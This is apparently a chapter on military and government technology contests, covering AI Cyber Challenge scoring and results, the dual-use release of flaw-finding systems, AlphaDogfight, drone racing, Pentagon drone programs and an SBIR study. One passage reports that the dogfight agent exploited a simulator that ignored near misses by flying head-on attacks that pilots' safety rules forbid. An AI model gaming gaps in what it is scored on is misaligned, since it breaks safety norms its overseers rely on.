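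Proofs, patches and judgments lost value with time. An immediate entry earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organizers then multiplied a team's total for each task by a factor that depended on its accuracy, the share of its entries that were correct. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit this formula:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − accuracy)^4

A system that is right 90 percent of the time loses almost none of its points. At 50 percent it loses 6 percent, and at 40 percent it loses 13 percent.

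Suppose a task contains one flaw, and the value of an entry falls evenly over the time allowed. Leaving out the points for links and warnings, different systems would score as follows:

| What the system submits | Points | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a proof at once and a patch halfway through | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | 2 of 2 | 6.5 |
| the same, plus three wrong patches | 6.5 | 2 of 5 | 5.7 |
| a patch halfway through, without a proof | 4.5 | 1 of 1 | 4.5 |
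| a proof and a patch at the last minute | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 of 2 | 4.0 |
| a proof at once, without a patch | 2 | 1 of 1 | 2.0 |

In the 2025 contest, a system that only found flaws could earn at most 2 of the 8 points available for proving and repairing each one. In the 2016 final, a machine that only attacked could score as high as one that did every task. Teams in 2025 gained nothing by damaging rivals, and they could prove a flaw by making the program fail, so they didn't have to build attacks that seized control or stole data. The two contests offer the clearest comparison of scoring rules because the same agency set a similar problem twice and changed what it rewarded. But language models also arrived between the contests, so the technical results can't be attributed to the rules alone.

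The contest's accuracy penalty was mild. A system that submitted one false report for every true one could keep 94 percent of its points, though the maintainers of a volunteer project would soon stop reading reports from anyone with that record. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted to leave room for experimentation.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. One of the universities, KAIST, had won the rescue robot finals ten years earlier. Trail of Bits, a small company from New York, won $3 million, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million.

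| Team | Score | A problem during the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | nearly stopped scoring after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | nearly stopped after the fourth phase and lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | set its language model budget incorrectly |
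| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | had a bug in the code that submitted its patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | ran out of memory on its main computer early on |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the teams. Wireshark alone took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably caused two of the leading teams' systems to fail. Accuracy also mattered, as only about a third of Theori's patches were correct. Without the penalty for inaccuracy, Theori would have finished second and won another $1.5 million.

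To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary tools on the same flaws under ideal conditions. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63. A general-purpose coding agent, given the proofs, correctly patched 33 of them for about $120 in model fees. A system that did only these things, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped, since six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed. The models were most useful when a task pointed to a recent change in the code, or when the program accepted only inputs in a complicated format.

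Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent. DARPA compares this with 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal, though some of the improvement may come from differences in tasks and rules. DARPA puts the average cost at $152 a task, which excludes two years of development.

A patch that passes every automatic test can still be wrong. The coding agent produced 53 patches that passed, and two experts who read them rejected 20. When a program could get stuck in an endless loop, for instance, a common mistake was to limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches incorrect. Shellphish made no such errors, probably because it filtered its patches strictly and submitted few.

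### The real flaws

The systems also earned points for finding flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, reports 27. The later counts came after more checking, and the sources may also differ on when to count two crashes as one flaw.

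Engineers from Ada Logics reproduced all 27 of the flaws on Woeste's list, but not all of them mattered to the projects' maintainers. Some had already disappeared because the code had changed since the contest. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already reported another, which the project hadn't fixed. Others didn't meet the project's definition of a security problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, tell users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a file that triggers an exception there doesn't reveal a security flaw.

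Woeste says that many of the findings were valid and that maintainers fixed some of them, but she does not say how many they accepted as security flaws. The 27 are therefore good evidence that the systems can find genuine faults in real code, but weaker evidence of how much the contest itself improved security.

The teams' later work is more informative, because maintainers have judged more of it. Woeste gives these figures:

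| Team | Flaws found since the contest | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 of them fixed |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related parts, 10 elsewhere | not given |

The affected programs include the printing system CUPS and the web language PHP. Maintainers have no reason to accept a false report from a contest team, so their confirmations are the best evidence that the work lasted beyond the contest. DARPA and ARPA-H also encouraged continued work by adding $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on real projects.

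### Published systems that others couldn't run

Any team that accepted prize money had to release its software as open source, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, which advised the organizers. DARPA released four systems on the day it announced the winners, and the other three followed. The rule was stricter than the one for the desert races, where teams had to publish papers about their vehicles but could keep their software private.

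More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the seven systems were largely unusable outside the teams that had written them. Each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. All seven teams had separately built the same supporting software, for example to track spending on language models. Because the systems couldn't be separated into parts, researchers couldn't combine one team's way of finding flaws with another's way of repairing them.

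Chin and colleagues wrote OSS-CRS, a common framework that runs systems for finding and fixing security flaws on a single computer. Moving each main part of Team Atlanta's system into it took between one and about four days of work. They then ran the ported system on eight open-source projects, with a limit of $50 in model fees and 24 hours for each, and found ten new flaws, three of them serious. By the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed one.

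Chin and colleagues were offering a remedy for the problem they described, and four of the seven teams in their survey had already released a version or a guide for running their systems locally. Chin and colleagues had also worked on Team Atlanta's entry, and a stranger would have needed longer than they did. Their general point still holds, because the publication rule gave everyone the code but no rule funded the work of making it usable. DARPA had done more for usability in the robot contests, where it funded the Gazebo simulator as a shared tool from the start.

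The contest's tasks have been easier to reuse than its systems. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the contest's Java flaws to compare ways of arranging language models. If other studies use the planted flaws too, they will become a benchmark, and the DARPA organizers' 2025 view of a realistic flaw will influence what researchers count as progress.

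### Checking reports before they reach maintainers

Security researchers generally tell a program's maintainers about a flaw in private and give them time to fix it before publishing. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest, followed this practice with OSTIF and Ada Logics. They privately sent each project proof of the flaw and advice on repairs, then kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed, which was already the standard limit.

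In a less usual step, outside engineers checked every finding first. Maintainers had good reason to want this, because a machine can now produce a plausible report in minutes, and the person who has to decide whether it is true may be an unpaid volunteer. Chin and colleagues report that curl, one of the projects in the contest, ended its rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, criticized Google for reporting genuine flaws without supplying repairs.

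The teams also had to learn how to approach open-source maintainers. Jeff Diecks, who led OpenSSF's work on the contest, said on the podcast that some projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting a patch. The teams' working group suggested opening a discussion first, explaining how the team found the flaw, and attaching the patch for the maintainers to consider. Woeste also concludes that a system should read a project's documentation and drop findings the project doesn't regard as security flaws.

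These habits have a fair chance of lasting, because OpenSSF now hosts a group where the teams meet and has taken over two of their projects. But the contest's sponsors paid for Ada Logics' checking, and somebody will have to keep paying for it if findings multiply. People outside the group can also run the published tools without checking anything.

### Whether publication helped attackers

Criminals can also use tools built to help maintainers find flaws. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone might adapt the published systems to generate attacks, use their survey of techniques to build better attack tools, or exploit the newly found flaws before users have installed a fix. They report no case of any of these, but that is only modest evidence of safety, because attackers rarely say which tools they used, and the systems were hard for anyone to run for much of the first year.

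The organizers published the tools but withheld details of unrepaired flaws. Withholding the details protects the projects in the contest, but anyone can now run the same software on thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues defend publication because the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can move faster than attackers. OSS-Fuzz has long followed the same reasoning.

Their argument is strongest for new code, because maintainers can check a change before they release it and attackers normally see it only afterwards. The advantage is smaller for code already in use. Maintainers had fixed 36 of the 62 flaws that Fuzzing Brain found and 9 of Team Atlanta's 25, so 42 remained open when Woeste wrote. A criminal running the same tool on the same project might well find some of those flaws. Even a fix protects only the people who install it, and the change to the code shows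 everyone else where the flaw was.

Publishing the systems probably helped defenders more than attackers, but by less than supporters of publication suggest. Criminals and intelligence services could already use fuzzing tools and commercial language models, and finding a crash is several steps short of breaking into a computer. Volunteer projects, by contrast, had few alternatives to the published systems. The armed forces rely on many of the same programs and can also use the published systems, either to protect their own computers or to look for ways into other people's.

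### The contest and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations for use in securing their own software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The AI Cyber Challenge had focused on finding and repairing flaws and did not extend to exploiting them.

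DARPA listed adapting AI models to security work among its goals, but no documented evidence links the newer models' abilities to the contest. The finalists did depend on commercial models, and about 94 percent of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies also had strong commercial reasons to make their models good at programming, and a model that understands code well is likely to be better at spotting mistakes in it.

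Zhang and colleagues, who have a stake in the answer, argue that the contest's methods are still useful because language models invent findings and give different answers on different runs. The contest systems deal with this by requiring a crash that anyone can reproduce and a patch that passes the project's tests. The error rates partly support their argument, since the two best teams' patches were wrong about half as often as those of the coding agent working alone. But the agent ran on a model from early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible.

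DARPA and Anthropic also treated a dual-use capability in opposite ways. DARPA required publication, which gave the tools to volunteer projects and everyone else. Anthropic chose who could use its model, which kept it from criminals but also from projects not on its list. Both approaches affect OSS-CRS, whose users can change its language model by editing a settings file and can run a model on their own computers. The published systems will therefore improve as models do, and a company's restrictions won't apply to someone who uses a downloadable model.

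## Air combat and drone contests

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, tested whether a program flying a simulated fighter jet could shoot down an opponent, whereas its second software security contest gave most of its points for repairs. Later contests have moved closer to actual weapons. Besides cash, the armed forces and arms makers now offer winners jobs, follow-on contracts and orders for thousands of drones. They also ask entrants to publish much less than DARPA did in its earlier contests.

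### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the trials to attract programmers to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a research program on how pilots and AI could share the work of flying a fighter. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin, Georgia Tech's research institute and Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland. Each team wrote a program, or agent, to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range dogfights using only guns.

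In the first round, the agents fought five opponents that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had programmed (Host, 2020, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). The teams then fought one another. DARPA had planned a live final in Las Vegas, but the pandemic forced it online. The top four agents came from Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences and PhysicsAI, DefenceTalk reported.

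Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they work and gradually changes its behavior to earn more. On August 20 its agent, which had won the tournament, faced an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently finished the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent beat him in all five fights (*Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

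The 5 to 0 score overstates what the agent could have done in the air. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but said the simulation was far from real F-16 training, Aviation Today (2020) reported. The agent always had exact information about the state of both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight. Banger had to look for his opponent through a virtual reality headset, and he couldn't feel the acceleration that helps a pilot judge a turn. The agent also faced only one pilot, in five fights in one session, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do against pilots in general.

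Another objection was that the agent often flew almost straight at Banger and fired as the two aircraft closed. Air Force training rules forbid gun attacks from the front and require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, because two jets flying nose to nose can collide within seconds. Banger had followed those rules throughout his career. The simulator did not penalize near misses, so the agent had no incentive to learn the rules.

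The contest partly measured willingness to risk a collision, which is harmless in a simulation. This is a limitation even if, as one could argue, the rules exist to protect people during practice and an enemy in wartime would ignore them. Like the teams in the vehicle races, a reinforcement learning agent adapts to whatever the organizers test, but it does so automatically, over a huge number of practice fights.

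Dan Javorsek, who ran the program for DARPA, said the trials were meant to increase trust in AI, whoever won. They had mixed success in building that trust. The agent clearly earned respect for its shooting, but a pilot flying beside the agent would want to know that it keeps a safe distance.

Heron turned to military customers within days. Its vice president of research told Janes that the company wanted to put its software on small drones and take a larger part in Skyborg, an Air Force program for cheap autonomous aircraft. Shield AI, a defense company, bought Heron in 2021. Civilian researchers also benefited from the trials, because DARPA streamed the fights and Lockheed Martin's team described its second-place agent in a conference paper.

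### Training rules in a real jet

ACE next put agents into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had modified to imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, an agent fought practice dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

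The simulator had left out some safety rules, but the agents now had to follow the same training rules as human pilots, including the minimum distances. Pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, but DARPA said in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The team started with defensive maneuvers before moving on to attacks. The vehicle races had similar precautions.

DARPA broadcast every simulated dogfight in 2020 and announced the score, but it did not disclose who won the later dogfights with real jets. Outsiders know that an agent without safety rules beat a pilot in a simulator and that agents with safety rules flew safely in a real jet, but not whether the agents still had an advantage under those rules. That result would be more useful to anyone working on safe autonomy.

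By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and combat beyond visual range was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The objection about perfect information matters more beyond visual range, where an aircraft has only the information about its opponent that its own sensors and friendly forces can supply.

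The Air Force has begun buying uncrewed jets that will fly alongside its fighters. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that six other companies would compete to develop the jets' autonomy software. Anduril, an American arms maker, finished its first Fury jet at a new Ohio factory in July.

### Drone racing at universities

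In autonomous drone racing, a small aircraft flies through a series of gates as fast as it can, using its own sensors and computer. The same skills would help a drone inspect a damaged building and help a weapon whose operator has lost the radio link, so both universities and arms makers have taken an interest.

Lockheed Martin sponsored a $1 million race for AI drones in 2019. A drone from MAVLab, a research group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, won the race but then lost to a human pilot (Pressman, 2019, *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*).

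The best-documented result came from the University of Zurich, whose researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that Swift, a drone trained partly by reinforcement learning, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Unlike Heron's agent, which received exact information, Swift had to locate the gates with its own camera. It lost four races after colliding with its opponent, two after colliding with a gate, and four because it was slower. The researchers practiced on the same indoor course, so the result measures speed on a familiar track and is only weak evidence of how Swift would fly somewhere new.

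Abu Dhabi's state research council and the Drone Champions League now run one of the largest contests. The 2025 contest drew 14 teams from university laboratories, research institutes and start-ups, including some from China and the United States, according to Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi's $1 million prize pool*. MAVLab won three of the four competitions, and its drone beat human pilots.

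A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next final, in January 2026. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes how Kim waited for the AI drone to make a mistake and then passed it. The match was the best of nine races, and City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* reports that it went to the last one, so Kim won five to four. That margin is too narrow to show whether people or machines are better. Dajani was writing for the website of the institute whose drone lost, so she had no motive to flatter Kim.

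Stephane Timpano, who heads the organizing body, told DroneDJ that the AI teams had improved because of better software, not hardware. The organizers also put several autonomous drones on the course at once, so teams had to avoid collisions as well as fly fast. This brings the sport closer to conditions in civilian airspace, where drones share the sky with others, and to the swarms that armies want.

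Universities hold similar contests. Twenty-five teams entered an autopilot race for small fixed-wing aircraft at Purdue University in December 2025. They flew in a hall with a million dollars' worth of tracking cameras, which commercial and defense partners also use to check drone control software, according to Purdue University's *Purdue twins win racing competition for fixed-wing drones*.

### Anduril's AI Grand Prix

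Anduril launched its own race, the AI Grand Prix, in 2026. It isn't strictly a military-sponsored competition, because a company rather than a defense agency runs it. Its founding partners are the Drone Champions League, the drone maker Neros and JobsOhio, Ohio's private economic development corporation. *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that JobsOhio had already given Anduril a $310 million grant.

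Teams of up to eight people write software for identical drones and can't change the hardware. Online qualifying ran from May to July, and a physical qualifier was set for September in Southern California. According to the Drone Champions League, the organizers planned the final for November in Columbus, Ohio, and intend to hold later seasons in Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

The AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* set out a prize pool of $500,000 and the chance of a job at Anduril for one member of the winning team. The candidate must be at least 18 and may need a US security clearance. Someone who isn't a "U.S. person" can get an offer only if Anduril has a critical vacancy in that person's country. If nobody takes the job, each team member receives another $10,000, so a full team would receive $80,000 in total.

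The rules bar Russian citizens, but no other nationality, from competing or watching. Anyone aged 14 to 17 can register with a parent's consent, and parents can register younger children. If a winner is a minor, Anduril says it will work with the family on an externship. Arms makers have long sponsored school robotics contests, but few of those contests end with a job offer from the sponsor.

Entrants keep ownership of their code. Anduril and its partners may use it only to run and judge the competition, and their access ends with the season. However, every participant irrevocably consents to being contacted by the company's recruiters, and Anduril owns all broadcasts of the event. The company therefore gains little technology from the contest, but for a modest half a million dollars it gets a list of young engineers from around the world, ranked by their skill at this kind of work.

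Anduril's rules, unlike those of DARPA's desert races, don't require teams to publish. A university team may write a paper about its software, but a start-up can keep everything secret.

### The Gauntlets

The Pentagon offers a much larger reward in its Drone Dominance program, which it launched in December 2025 with plans to spend $1 billion. The program buys small, cheap attack drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, in which soldiers and other military operators fly and score the drones. Officials use the rankings to decide how many drones to order from each company.

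*Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) puts the overall aim at about 300,000 drones by 2028, with the price falling from about $5,000 to $2,300 each. The first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones.

In June, 49 companies brought 79 types of drone to Camp Grayling in Michigan to qualify for the second round of the Drone Dominance Program, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). At the main event that followed at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators made 1,858 flights with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones as a result.

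The Pentagon's drone competition had two categories, long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the first, and Neros won the second. Neros received an order for 14,000 drones and Perennial one for 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*), which together make up more than a third of the total. A company that just misses the ranking may get nothing, so a small difference in design can decide whether a young company survives.

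Officials reported fast progress. Only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometers in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 types that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15. Some of this progress is real, since companies had months to redesign their aircraft and a strong incentive to do so. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the second round came after a qualifying event that had removed most of the weaker entries, and the test took place at a different base.

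The Pentagon's ban on Chinese-made components and materials caused more trouble than range did. The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* reported that most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts failed to meet the requirement at first. The ban may have the program's largest civilian effect. Makers of farm and survey drones would also benefit from American motors and batteries if military orders make those parts cheap enough, though the factories could equally end up selling almost everything to the armed forces.

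Neros connects the weapons contests to drone racing. Competitive drone racers founded the company in 2023, it supplies the standard drone for Anduril's race, and it has earned roughly $100 million in Drone Dominance orders. Its winning model can fly itself to a target that an operator has picked, which keeps it useful when the enemy jams the radio link. There is no documentation of whether any racing software went into the weapon, and the company could have hired people with the same skills elsewhere.

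DARPA's Lift Challenge of 2026, a contest for drones that carry heavy loads, offered cash prizes, the older kind of reward. The winner lifted 3.84 times its own weight, just short of the target of four, so it received $1.25 million, half of the full first prize. DARPA published the results, and a student team from the University of Maryland won an award for aerodynamic design. The prize came with no guaranteed order, which makes such a contest less attractive to a company that needs customers but easier for a university to enter.

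The armed forces also hold contests for their own people. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* that the Pentagon picked an outside organization, USNDA, to run the contests, which officials value as a way to test equipment, share tactics and find talent.

### The prize for voice-directed swarms

On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is part of Special Operations Command, opened a contest for an "autonomous vehicle orchestrator". An operator would speak or type an order in plain language, and the software would turn it into instructions for a mixed group of vehicles. By comparison, programs in the 1987 naval speech test only had to transcribe sentences about ships.

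The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards, which the government expects to divide among several winners. Companies had 12 days to apply. The contest runs in stages called sprints. Any company that fails a sprint is eliminated, none can join late, and successful companies move directly to follow-on contracts.

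*Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes five phases that begin with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The first phase is close to civilian research on directing warehouse robots or rescue drones by voice, while the last covers the whole flight of a weapon. A company that joins for the first phase has to decide early how far it will go, because the rules reward those who stay to the end.

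The Pentagon did not announce the entrants, so public information about them comes from unnamed sources and documents that Bloomberg saw. A proposal from SpaceX and the AI company xAI succeeded, as did two from defense technology companies that named OpenAI as a partner. In one of the latter two, led by Applied Intuition, OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. Anthropic proposed a similar role for its Claude models, with human oversight, but was not selected, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

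Google was selected for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The AI companies' disagreements over military use thus affected who took part, though the contest went ahead without Google.

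By November 19, 2026, the Pentagon had named no winner. It said that it had advanced the program and would publish results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The statement described the criteria in general terms, such as whether the software works with any vehicle and helps operators understand what the machines are doing. How the judges weigh a misunderstood order against a slow one matters more. Word error rate would be a poor measure for a command to attack because it counts every word error equally.

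Such software now has a buyer. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Chinese contests

China's armed forces have also held contests for ground robots, drones and war-gaming software. The army has held trials for driverless ground vehicles since 2014, under a name that translates roughly as "Overcoming Obstacles". The air force ran a challenge for drone swarms in 2018. Entrants have included civilian universities, state arms makers and the military's own National University of Defense Technology.

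DARPA's influence on the format is fairly clear for vehicle contests. Two years after the Urban Challenge, China's civilian science foundation started an annual race for driverless cars, which has drawn both university and military teams. This race came before the army's own event, so the army had experienced teams to invite.

War-gaming contests have a similar mix of entrants. Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military's use of AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, has described a 2017 national final in which a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation beat teams of human players by seven games to one. In 2021 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that an AI opponent had beaten an experienced pilot in simulated air combat. The doubts about Heron's victory apply even more strongly here, because the newspaper had an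 incentive to report a success and there was no broadcast for outsiders to check.

The line between civilian and military universities is also less clear in China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese defense universities covers the so-called Seven Sons of National Defence, including Beijing Institute of Technology and Beihang University. These schools have close ties to the arms industry, although the armed forces don't run them. An army contest often extends work their engineers already do, whereas an American prize contest is more likely to reach people new to defense work.

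That contrast has limits. In a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing, CSET, the Georgetown research center, found that most suppliers of AI equipment were private companies founded after 2010. The Chinese military was therefore reaching beyond its traditional suppliers through ordinary contracts as well as contests.

### Who learns what

The contests differ in what they let outsiders see and in what they offer the winners:

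| Contest | What outsiders can see | What winners receive |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials | the fights, the scores and some technical papers | publicity that can lead to contracts |
| Abu Dhabi races | race results, lap times and papers from some teams | cash |
| AI Grand Prix | whatever Anduril broadcasts and teams choose to publish | cash and a possible job |
| Drone Dominance | rankings, order sizes and a few flight figures | orders for thousands of drones |
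| Swarm prize | the general aim, with results promised at the end | cash and follow-on contracts |

Contests that lead directly to a purchase tend to be less public, partly because a company that hopes to sell 14,000 drones will not publish its design, and partly because of secrecy about weapons. The AI Cyber Challenge was the most open and required prize winners to release their software. That rule would be hard to defend for an attack drone, because publishing the design would show others how to build a weapon.

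Sponsors learn the most from a closed contest because they see every entry under the same conditions, while each entrant sees only its own results and rank. If the ranking is public, a foreign army can also learn which companies the Pentagon trusts and how far their drones fly. This gives the army's own manufacturers targets to aim for but doesn't show them how to reach those targets.

People carry much of the know-how with them. A student who has trained a racing drone knows how to move a program from a simulator to a real aircraft, and can use that skill in farming, filming, rescue work or weapons. Export rules and security clearances control some of the later steps, but they do little to restrict a skill that universities in many countries already teach. The Abu Dhabi races bring Chinese and American teams together, and banning such meetings would slow civilian research while leaving the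 published papers available.

Governments have more control over what they publish about failures. After the second Gauntlet, officials announced figures on flights, range and rank. They could also report how often drones hit the wrong target, lost contact with their operators or endangered the people launching them. These counts would do little to help a rival build a drone, and they would let civilian engineers who use similar software learn from the accidents, as the joint analysis by MIT and Cornell did.

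## Open calls in the US Air Force: evidence from a natural experiment

The effect of the desert races on civilian research is partly guesswork because there is no comparison case without the prize. A US Air Force program for small companies offers firmer evidence because it ran two kinds of competition side by side and kept losing applicants' scores. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje et al., 2024) uses those scores to estimate how winning changed a company's later record.

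### Two kinds of competition

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) in 1982 to support small technology companies. In 2018 the program spent $3.11 billion across 11 federal agencies. The Defense Department accounted for $1.32 billion of that, and the Air Force had the largest program of the armed services. A winner first receives a small contract, called Phase 1, to show that an idea could work. It can then apply for a larger Phase 2 contract to build a prototype. None of the projects is classified.

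For decades the Air Force ran competitions in which it told companies what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft or a way to measure the health of "High Impedance Resistive Materials". Howell and colleagues call these competitions Conventional. In May 2018 the Air Force added Open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the service might need. Both kinds are open calls in the broad sense, since any eligible small company could apply, but only Open competitions let the company choose the problem.

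Open winners received about $50,000 for three months' work, and Conventional winners about $150,000 for nine. Open winners had to produce only a report on whether their product could serve the Air Force. A Conventional topic drew 14 applicants on average and had two or three winners, while an Open competition averaged 275 applicants and 147 winners.

Two worries motivated the reform. One was that the big arms makers had fallen behind in innovation. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same four researchers, these companies produced about 15 percent more innovations than similar firms in 1976 but 15 to 40 percent fewer by 2019, judging by patents and how often later patents cited them. The other worry was "SBIR mills", companies that live on one small award after another and rarely sell a finished product.

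### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Howell and colleagues compared applicants who just won with those who just missed, using a method called regression discontinuity.

Evaluators score each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the three scores and funds proposals from the top until the money runs out. Here is an invented competition with six applicants and money for three:

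| Company | Technology | Team | Commercial potential | Total | Award | Position from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | yes | 3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 | yes | 2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 | yes | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | no | −1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 | no | −2 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | no | −3 |

Company C won and company D lost by a single point, although D had the better technology score. If the competition's budget had been slightly larger, D would have won too. Suppose 200 competitions ended this way, and 54 of the narrow winners (27 percent) and 32 of the narrow losers (16 percent) later won a larger military contract. The award then raised the chance of winning such a contract by about 11 percentage points.

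Few companies sit right at the line, so the main estimate uses every applicant and gives those nearest the line the most weight:

weight = 1 − |position| / (largest position in the competition + 0.01)

In the example, C and D each get a weight of 0.67, B and E each get 0.34, and A and F get weights near zero. The calculation also allows for success rising steadily with a company's position, so only a jump at the line between losing and winning counts as an effect of winning.

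The method would fail if officials could move a favored company above the funding cutoff. But three people score each proposal independently, and the budget determines the cutoff. For 81 percent of applicants, at least one of the three scores did not match the final decision. Companies did not cluster just above the cutoff. Narrow winners and losers also looked similar before the award, with a clear difference in only one of 22 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

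### What winning changed

The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023. The effects below are in percentage points:

| Later outcome | Share of all companies | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
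| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

Only two of the Conventional effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, and both only weakly: the rise in later Conventional awards and the fall in patents. So a Conventional award mostly helped a company win more awards of the same kind, which is the pattern the reformers complained about. An Open award, worth a third as much, made the other outcomes more likely.

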